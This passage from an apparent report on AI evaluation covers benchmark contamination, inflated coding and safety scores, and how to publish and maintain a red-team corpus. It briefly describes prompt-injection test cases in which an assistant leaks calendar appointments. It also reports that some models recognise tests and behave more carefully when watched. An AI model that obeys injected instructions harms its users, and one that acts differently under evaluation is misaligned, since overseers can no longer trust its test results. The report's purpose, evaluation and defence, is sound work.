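The audit also found contamination. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to try to draw out the answer. GPT-5 already had the answer, so in cases of strong contamination another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's identification code alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so the audit is strong evidence of contamination but doesn't show how much it raised scores.

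This can happen without anyone deliberately training on a benchmark. The programs, complaints and repairs were all public on the projects' own pages, and AI companies train on such pages. A jailbreak that a team copies from a forum was also already public on the kind of page AI companies train on.

Contamination and unfair tests made each other worse, because an unfair test penalises a capable model that hasn't seen the answer and rewards one that has. A model could pass one task only by adding a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when the real project had introduced that setting. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. In the previous six months, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. We can't attribute that rise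 to those tasks, but an effect of this size could hide any real progress.

Scores can also rise when neither the model nor the tasks change. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, computer environment and limits in its version of the test, and the models it reran scored significantly higher. Someone comparing scores from before and after the upgrade could have thought the models had improved. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history, because otherwise a model could look up the fix during the test.

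### Finding a replacement

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. One day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported on a review of 100 random tasks, in which the most common problem was tests that barely checked the required function. One task required letting people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests accepted only a wrong answer.

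OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, after an audit of its own in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass probably explain some of those points. Contamination was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

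Both benchmarks were built from old repairs, whose tests were written for another purpose. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, uses tasks written for it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists 150 tasks, which implies at least 6,000 hours of skilled work. Hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria determine whether a repair would be good enough to accept. Epoch AI takes the scores from Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, so readers have to trust a company with a commercial interest in the results.

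Cognition released a harder edition of its benchmark in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of six models on both editions, and all of them fell, by between 9 and 26 points. The new tasks are harder by design, with reference repairs that change 89% more lines of code on average, so these falls are not evidence of overfitting. The differences between the falls are harder to interpret. SWE-2 dropped from third of the six to last, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to tasks like the old ones, or because it copes badly with large tasks. Only new tasks of the old difficulty could show which explanation is right.

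### Four ways to get an inflated score

Benchmark scores can rise for at least four reasons without a matching improvement in the system, and fixing one may not fix another.

*Contamination* occurs when benchmark items or their answers appear in the training data. In a coding benchmark, it does harm because the model has seen the answers. In a safety benchmark, the right response is usually to refuse, so seeing the answer reveals little, and the model instead learns that a particular text is an attack. It can learn this from papers and forum posts that quote a famous jailbreak, since they usually identify it as one.

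A team can *tune the design to the score* without training on the items. Suppose a team runs the calendar test, finds that its assistant emails appointments to strangers, and adds a filter for outgoing email. The score becomes perfect, but an attacker can still get the appointments by having the assistant open a web address that contains them. Asking the model to recite the test would not detect this problem, because the model was never trained on the test items.

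*Repeated selection of the best result* can inflate a score by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on a 500-item benchmark, and each version has a true failure rate of 5%, with failures independent across versions and items. The versions will fail on 25 items on average, but the best-scoring one will typically fail on only about 16. If the developer releases that version, its published failure rate will be just over 3%, but its expected failure rate on new items will still be 5%. Keeping the items private doesn't prevent this, since the developer only needs to see the scores.

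*Safety training on published prompts* is the hardest to judge. A developer may train the model to refuse well-known attacks, and this is often a good idea. Real attackers copy published attacks, so refusing them makes the model safer, whereas memorising an old software repair doesn't make a model more useful. But after such training, the benchmark no longer measures how the model would respond to an attack its developer hasn't seen.

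The coding results don't show how large this last effect is, and comparing scores on public and unpublished safety tests doesn't always show it either. For example, Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with one of its own in its safety index. Its own test checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques, so a lower score there could just mean that the attacks were harder. A team that wants to know whether a model has overfitted to published safety prompts needs new items that match the published ones.

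### Checking public items against new ones

Suppose a model fails on 10 of 500 public items, or 2%, and on 18 of 200 new ones, or 9%. The gap is 7 percentage points. With failure rates *p₁* and *p₂* on *n₁* and *n₂* items, an approximate 95% interval is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here the ± term is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from 2.8 to 11.2 points. The formula is a little rough with only 10 failures in one group, but a method based on Wilson intervals gives a similar range, 3.4 to 11.9 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

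About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 200 new items, so adding more public items would barely reduce it. With 400 new items and the same rates, the interval would narrow to 3.9–10.1 points.

The interval covers only chance. If the new items happen to be harder, the same gap would appear in a model that had never seen the public ones. A fair match needs:

- **The same sources and mixture.** If a third of the public items are hidden instructions in web pages, a third of the new ones should be too, with similar languages, harms and lengths.
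- **The same selection rule.** If the team kept the new items because a recent model failed them, but didn't select the public ones that way, the new ones will look harder.
- **The same test conditions.** The number of tries, the tools and the judge must be identical. People should also check the judge on both groups, because it may recognise familiar attacks more reliably than unfamiliar ones.
- **No earlier exposure.** Someone should have written the new items after the model's training ended, or kept them private until the test.

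The easiest way to match private items to public ones is to write them together. A team can write 700 items, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the other 200 private. Near copies must stay on the same side of the split. If 62 of the 63 versions of the simulation template from Dziemian and colleagues' contest were published, the remaining private one would hardly be new.

A team that starts with an existing public benchmark can't do this, but it can check whether its new items are as hard as the public ones by using an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. Suppose that model fails on 30 of the 500 public items (6%) and 14 of the 200 new ones (7%). The new items seem only slightly harder, which leaves 6 points of the newer model's 7-point gap unexplained. But the older model's results add uncertainty. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the interval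 for those 6 points is 0.2 to 11.8, so a team that expects to need this adjustment should write more than 200 new items. The older model's overall failure rate should also be similar to the newer model's, because a model that fails on nearly everything can't show which set is harder.

Reworded items help explain a gap. In the calendar test, a team could keep the web page and the request for appointments but rewrite the hidden instruction. If the model ignores the published wording but obeys the new one, it has probably learned to recognise the wording. If it resists both but fails when the instruction arrives in an email, what it learned about web pages doesn't carry over to other material. Rewriting can accidentally make an attack clearer or more persuasive, so reviewers who don't know which version is the original should check that both make the same request equally clearly.

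### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Keeps the exact items out of training data | Outsiders can't check the items or the scoring |
| Split by date | Uses only items newer than the model's training data | Few items qualify, and each new model needs newer ones |
| Split by source | Shows whether results carry over to another contest, project or forum | Sources also differ in difficulty |
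| Regular renewal | Replaces items that developers have trained on or tuned to | Expensive, and interrupts comparisons over time |
| Marker strings | Lets developers find and remove benchmark files from training data | Works only if developers cooperate and copies keep the marker |

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. However, the contestants who write the attacks know the techniques, and so do developers who receive successful attacks after a contest. Privacy therefore protects the exact items better than the techniques behind them. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the items to the developer's servers, and needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them for training.

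The history of SWE-bench Pro is a good argument against keeping everything private. An outsider found serious faults within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because the tasks were public. If every task had been secret, people might have kept trusting a benchmark that was about 30% broken. Gray Swan publishes its methods and a changelog and invites people to report errors, which helps, but a reader still can't spot a badly written item.

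A compromise is to publish a random sample of the items, let an independent auditor read the rest, and release each set when it is retired. The evaluator should also limit how many versions of a model a developer can submit, or at least publish how many were submitted. Otherwise the developer can keep submitting versions and choose the one that scored highest by chance.

Renewing a benchmark requires running several models on both the old and the new edition. Without Cognition's scores for six models on both editions of FrontierCode, a reader could mistake a 20-point fall between editions for a sudden decline in AI coding. Safety teams can renew their items more easily when people are already producing attacks, as in Gray Swan's latest contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Someone still has to check each attack, match it to the older ones and write a harmless counterpart.

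A *marker string*, also called a canary string, is a long random text that appears in every file of a benchmark and nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, it has almost certainly seen a marked file. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, and OpenAI recommends both markers and password protection. But a blog post that quotes ten test prompts will probably omit the string, and so will the forum where the prompts first appeared, so a model that can't recite the string may still have seen every item.

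I would be wary of choosing only one of these for most teams with a modest budget. A sensible minimum would be a marked public set that anyone can inspect, a smaller private set from the same random split, and enough money to replace the private set once its items become familiar.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations in late 2026 found that some models can detect when they are being tested. This differs from contamination, since a model can recognise a test it has never seen. For example, an assistant might detect that every appointment in a calendar is invented, or that a company has no customers and only one suspicious email, and then behave more carefully than it would with a real user.

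Comparing results on old and new items won't detect a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. If the new items look as artificial as the old ones, the model may behave well on both, and there will be no gap. Private items and marker strings don't help either. Evaluators need test accounts and tasks that resemble real use, and they can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model may not mention that it recognises a test, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

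## Publishing the corpus and keeping it usable

A team may hold back some test items to keep them out of training data, but a corpus is of little use if nobody else can read it. The team has to decide how much of each record to release. It then has to keep the published material working, which has proved hard even for collections of ordinary software bugs.

### How much of each record to release

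The parts of a record can carry different risks. Suppose a tester used a long role-play prompt to get instructions for making a poison. The reply could help a poisoner directly. The prompt could be more dangerous if it also gets the model to answer questions about explosives. The team's labels would not help anyone do harm. A team can publish more if it decides on each part separately instead of on the record as a whole.

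| Release level | What readers receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exact inputs, outputs, logs and labels | The calendar leak, once the developer has had time to repair it |
| Redacted text | The same, with marked placeholders for dangerous steps or personal details | The poison report, without the recipe |
| Access on request | The full text, for people whom the team has checked and who accept its conditions | A prompt that still makes several current models answer almost any harmful request |
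| Description only | A summary, the labels, the system and the date | A report involving sexual images of children |

Redaction should leave the failure visible. If an assistant revealed somebody's home address, the team should replace it with an invented address in the same format, because a blank would hide what kind of information the assistant gave away. Each person needs their own placeholder, used consistently, so that readers can follow who wrote what. Real names also tend to remain in screenshots, file names and agents' logs. Altering the text can change how a model responds, so the team has to run the redacted version before offering it as a test.

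If records are available only on request, somebody has to answer the requests for as long as the corpus exists. Esposito and Falessi (2024), in *VALIDATE*, looked for the datasets behind 50 studies that predict software vulnerabilities. They could access 22 online, and authors supplied another nine by email, but the other 19 were unavailable. Probably few of those authors had a safety reason for withholding data. A team that restricts records should therefore say who decides on requests, how long a decision takes and who will hold the files if the team breaks up.

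Sexual images of children should never enter the corpus, even in redacted form. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave reporters guidance on such images. A corpus team needs legal advice before it invites reports. Working passwords, which agents sometimes reveal, are simpler to handle. The team removes them and tells the owner to change them.

Licences also limit what a team can publish. Whoever writes a forum post normally owns its wording, but not the fact that a model failed. A team without permission to republish the post can summarise it in its own words and link to the original. Contest organisers and model providers may set further conditions on prompts and outputs, so each record needs a licence field. The corpus needs a licence too, and one that forbids commercial use could prevent the companies that have to fix the models from using it.

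### Telling the developer first

Security researchers usually tell a developer about a vulnerability before they tell the public, so that attackers don't learn of it while it is still open. This makes most sense when the developer can repair the problem quickly. In Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which dates from August 2026, the non-profit evaluator distinguishes between two kinds of problem:

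- *Security vulnerabilities* are reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people could soon use them to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible repair exists.
- *Behavioural flaws* make up most of what Transluce looks for, including flattery, manipulation, deception and hate speech.

Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce then publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the vulnerability and both sides agree to wait. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people or just leave them using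 a product they would otherwise avoid.

The calendar leak looks like a security vulnerability, since the developer could make the assistant ask before sending anything to an outsider. A team that notified the developer on 11 March would publish by 10 May. A chatbot that praises every business plan, however bad, has a behavioural flaw. It may have no specific fix, criminals gain little from knowing about it, and customers can choose another product.

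Universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, are harder to classify. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a specific fix, and a developer may only be able to train the model to refuse one wording. A fixed publication deadline is still useful in such cases, because without one the developer could delay publication indefinitely by saying it is still working on a fix.

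Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. A corpus team should therefore notify every developer it believes to be affected. Each record should give the date of that notice, any reply, and whether the report was already public. People who receive reports told the researchers that they need to know whether a report is already public to set priorities, but only two of the 12 systems collect this information.

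There is a good case for publishing as much of the corpus as possible, because readers can then check the labels, other developers can test their own models, and the developer at fault has more reason to act. Transluce adds that public knowledge of a flaw can help people choose safer products.

The case for restriction is strongest for attacks on open-weight models. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so an attack on one may work for as long as anybody runs it. A 60-day delay therefore achieves little. Longpre and colleagues warn of another risk, that a central store of flaws could attract people looking for unrepaired weaknesses, and they designed FLARE-AI not to keep reports by default. A corpus team has to keep reports, but it can store attacks on unrepaired flaws on a separate system from the public files.

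Publishing openly seems the better default, since most failures are of little use to attackers. Every restriction should come with a written reason and a review date, or a temporary precaution will become permanent. Transluce may also withhold some attack texts so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples, and a corpus team could do the same.

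### What happened to five collections of bugs

Published tests can stop working even if nobody changes them. In July 2022, Zhu and Rubio-González ran five collections of Java bugs to see how many of the bugs still behaved as they had when published.

| Collection | Bugs | Age when tested | Still reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | Mixed; first release in 2014 | 96.9% |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 32 months | 69.0% |
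| Bears | 251 | 46 months | 54.6% |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 15 months | 29.8% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 57 months | 26.6% |

The collections define "reproducible" differently, but this explains little of the gap. BugSwarm has the strictest definition, and its figure rises to 77.5% under the loosest one, which requires only that some test fails on the faulty version and none fails on the fixed version. The other collections' figures barely change.

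Defects4J is the only one of the five built by hand, and its maintainers keep copies of the components its programs need on their own server. GrowingBugs used the same framework but did not add the components for its new bugs to that server. All 112 of the bugs in Defects4J from the JacksonDatabind project still worked, compared with 12 of the 39 in GrowingBugs. Bugs.jar ran every bug ten times before publication, which filters out tests that fail at random but can't protect against later changes elsewhere.

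Before making this comparison, the researchers had followed BugSwarm's 1,795 bugs for 13 months, running all of them about every 12 days. Of these, 1,124 (62.6%) broke at least once, and 275 (15.3%) broke repeatedly. The 1,606 breakages, about 120 a month, came in bursts, with a median of 14 new breakages per round and a maximum of 379.

BugSwarm already stored each bug in a *container*, a package that holds a program together with the software around it. But the containers still fetched components from the internet whenever somebody ran them. The researchers found 11 causes of breakage and wrote repairs for ten, which they applied 2,948 times. Five causes accounted for most of these repairs:

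- Servers stopped accepting an old encryption standard (24.8%).
- Unofficial sources of software for the Ubuntu operating system disappeared, although the bugs didn't actually need them (23.0%).
- An old release of Ubuntu moved to a new address (13.3%).
- The main library of Java components began refusing unencrypted connections (11.5%).
- A server that supplied particular versions of Java's development software went offline (10.7%).

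In all five cases the faulty program was unchanged, but something outside it had changed. The researchers therefore saved the required components inside the containers of 1,700 bugs that were then working, which made the containers only 5.1% larger on average. Over the next eight months, 82% to 87% of these bugs worked in each round without further repairs. The researchers got 1,257 of the 1,700 to run without an internet connection, and at least 95% of those worked in every round.

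The 95% figure leaves out the 443 bugs that still needed the internet. A fairer measure counts all 1,795 bugs. In the last round, 1,450 of the bugs with saved components worked, or 81% of the original collection. The official version, which had the same repairs but no saved components, reached 69%. The gain from 69% to 81% is worthwhile for so little extra storage, though smaller than the 95% figure suggests.

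AI tests depend on outside parts too, such as live web pages, email services and the judge. If the judge is a model that a company hosts, an update can change every score even when the tested systems stay the same. Using an open-weight judge and saving its weights avoids this. A team that prefers a closed judge can keep a few hundred human-labeled outputs and regularly have the judge rescore them to detect changes.

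### Lost datasets and mismatched copies

Some collections disappear altogether. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 151 software corpora, of which 143 had been released. At the time of the survey, 18 (11.9% of the 151) had received updates, 115 were available but unchanged, and 10 (6.6%) were gone. Four of the lost corpora had been on institutions' web pages that no longer loaded. Hosting services had removed two, one was behind a dead shortened link, and one team had accidentally lost its data. Many of the surviving corpora are only a few years old, so the share that disappears will probably grow.

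Keeping several copies of a dataset can cause a different problem, because the copies may not match. NASA released 14 datasets about faults in its software, which researchers used to test methods of predicting where bugs would be. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, compared the copies on NASA's own site with those in Promise, a public research repository. Twelve datasets were in both places, and the two copies of each differed in how many measurements they gave for each module of code. For four of the twelve, the copies also differed in the number of modules.

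The NASA and Promise copies of the PC2 dataset both listed 5,589 modules, but 4,004 of them had missing values in NASA's copy and none did in the Promise copy. A researcher who discarded incomplete entries would therefore have kept 1,585 modules from NASA's copy or all 5,589 from the Promise copy.

A review of fault prediction research found that 58 of 208 studies had used NASA's data. Shepperd and colleagues looked at five papers from a leading journal and had to email the authors to find out which copy of the data each paper had used. They accept that many of the differences between copies were small, but the differences between competing prediction methods were often small too, so the choice of copy could affect which method appeared better. They also found modules recorded as having 1.1 lines of code, an impossible value that hardly any users of the data had mentioned.

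Attempts to clean the data produced more versions. *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* (Gray, Bowes and colleagues, 2011) had already described one cleaning procedure. Shepperd's team published another, with two possible results, and *The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* (2016) added rules for errors that this second procedure had missed. The site hosting Shepperd's cleaned files then went out of service, and Shepperd, Song and colleagues moved the files to the repository figshare as *NASA MDP Software Defects Data Sets* (2018). By then, "the NASA data" could refer to at least six different versions.

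A popular set of jailbreaks could easily end up in several versions under one name, as people download it, remove duplicates, correct labels and repost it. To prevent confusion, each edition needs a version number, a permanent address and a *checksum*, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Even a one-character change almost always produces a different code, so two researchers can compare codes to see whether they have the same data.

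### How an AI corpus decays

A corpus of AI red-team reports can go out of date in at least six ways. The team maintaining it can prevent some of these, but can do little about the others beyond keeping a good record.

| Kind of decay | What the team can prevent | What it can only record |
|---|---|---|
| Dead links | Save a copy of the page, if the law and the licence allow | When the link last worked |
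| Withdrawn models | Keep the weights, if they are downloadable | The withdrawal date and the saved outputs |
| Silent updates behind an unchanged name | Request a dated version, if the developer offers one | The date of every run and any sudden change in results |
| Repaired failures | Nothing, and nobody should want to | The first version that resisted the attack, and the number of runs |
| Tests that every model passes | Add harder tests, which delays the problem | When the test stopped separating models |
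| Outdated categories | Use permanent codes, which make conversion easier | The codebook version behind each label |

A container can preserve the calendar test's invented appointments, saved web page and scoring program, and even an open-weight model. For a closed model, it holds only the program that sends requests to the company's servers. After the company withdraws the model, people can still relabel the saved outputs or try a new judge on them, but they can't find out what the model would have done with a different prompt.

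Silent model updates are harder to notice than broken software because an updated model keeps answering, whereas a Java program that can't find a component stops with an error message. Suppose the assistant leaked the calendar in 7 of 50 runs in March and in none of 50 in June, under the same product name. If the true rate were still 14%, the chance of seeing no leaks in June would be about 0.05% (0.86⁵⁰). Even at a true rate of 7%, the bottom of the interval for March, the chance would be under 3%.

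So something has probably changed, but it could be the model, a filter, the assistant's built-in instructions or the team's own test software. The team can check by running the same test on an open-weight model with saved weights. If that model's results have shifted too, the fault is probably in the test software.

Failures should stay in the corpus after they are fixed. Tests that every model passes should stay too, although they no longer help rank the models. If every current model passes the same 195 of 200 tests, only the other five can distinguish them, and an average over all 200 makes the models look more alike than they are on those five.

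Categories can become outdated when the vocabulary changes or labelling falls behind. The AI Incident Database uses "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or be detected, and Paeth and colleagues planned to align the term with the OECD's "hazards". When the database had more than 750 incidents, its two main classification schemes covered only 214 and 188 of them. Anyone who counted harms with either scheme would have left out over 70% of the incidents, possibly without noticing. The editors also point out that a system can change during a long incident, in which case the record needs a list of versions with dates.

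### Depending on the people who maintain it

This upkeep needs people and money. Paeth and colleagues describe their database as a project they never expect to finish. Two much larger catalogues of software vulnerabilities have recently had problems with contracts and staffing.

MITRE runs the CVE catalogue under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In April 2025, CISA extended the contract hours before it was due to lapse, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). By then, some of the catalogue's board members had announced a separate foundation to keep it going. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million, with options that ran only until March 2026.

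The CVE program did not face a second funding crisis in March. longform.social (2026) reports that the board was told in January there would be "no funding cliff". However, daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the new contract as opaque even to board members.

In late 2026 the catalogue is still running, but its management remains unsettled. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to put it on a more formal footing, and officials' worry that rigid rules would make it harder to adapt. CISA published a plan for better data in September, but experts doubted it, partly because CISA had not released the figures needed to measure any improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A month later, news broke that CISA's head of vulnerability response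 was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). By November, CISA had a new framework for the programme (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

The National Vulnerability Database ran out of capacity. NIST contractors add severity scores, affected products and other details to its CVE entries. Their contract lapsed in February 2024 and the work almost stopped. NIST awarded a new contract that May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, when NIST had never managed more than 5,000. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries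 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

NIST was also slow to accept help. CISA began producing much the same details in May 2024, but NIST's software couldn't show who had supplied each piece of information. Rather than publish CISA's work as its own, NIST waited until it had finished updating the software in March 2025. A small corpus can avoid this problem by giving every label and correction a source field from the start, so outsiders can take over part of the work.

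On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every entry and began giving priority to those that meet its criteria for widespread risk. Its analysts had processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but submissions had risen by 263% in five years. NIST moved the backlog from before March to a "Not Scheduled" category, which it will return to as resources allow. This reduces the official backlog without reducing the number of unanalysed entries. Still, it is better than promising a date NIST cannot meet, because users now know that they may have to do the analysis themselves. In May, NIST accepted the auditors' recommendations, which include a strategic plan and a new target date.

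An AI corpus that relies on one researcher and one grant could fail quickly. Before publishing, a team should estimate how many new reports it can check each month and decide which ones it will leave unchecked.

### A maintenance routine

A two-part version number, such as 2.4, is enough for most corpora. The team raises the second part when it adds or corrects records, and the first when a change prevents readers from comparing old and new counts or scores. Every edition stays online, as the AI Incident Database's downloadable snapshots do. The team publishes a checksum for each edition and keeps a second copy with a different institution.

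The change log explains what changed and why. For an invented corpus, it might read:

- **2.4, 3 June.** Added 36 records from a new contest. Corrected the model version in record 118 after an email from a reader.
- **2.5, 2 September.** The calendar test found no leaks in 50 runs, down from 7 in March. Results on the saved open-weight model did not change.
- **3.0, 1 December.** Replaced the judge. Readers should not compare these scores with those from 2.5 or earlier, except for the four models that we scored with both judges.

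Scheduled reruns can become expensive. A full round of 200 tests, with 50 runs each on five models, takes 50,000 runs. A team could instead run 20 of the tests every month, which takes 5,000 runs, and save the full round for new editions. The 20 should include tests that models currently fail, tests that they pass and some harmless counterparts, and the five models should include the open-weight one with saved weights. A program can check the links at the same time. Once a year, somebody outside the team should try to run everything from the published files on a clean computer, with no internet connection except to the models under test.

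The team should write its retirement rules before it needs them, so that nobody can drop a test because of who fails it. For example, a test could leave the score once no current model has failed it in three full rounds. For each model, that means 0 failures in 150 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 2.5%. The test would stay in the corpus, and the team would rerun it once a year. A test with a faulty scoring rule would leave the score immediately. If the team has to delete a record for legal or privacy reasons, it should keep the identifier and a short note so that the gap doesn't look like an error. Each new edition is also a good time to review the restricted records, since developers may have repaired some of those failures and other people may have published the rest.

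The corpus needs a maintainer and a deputy, both with access to the hosting accounts. The public page should give their names and the date the funding ends. If nobody can take over, the maintainer should publish a last edition, mark the corpus as unmaintained and pass the restricted records to an institution that has agreed in advance to look after or destroy them.
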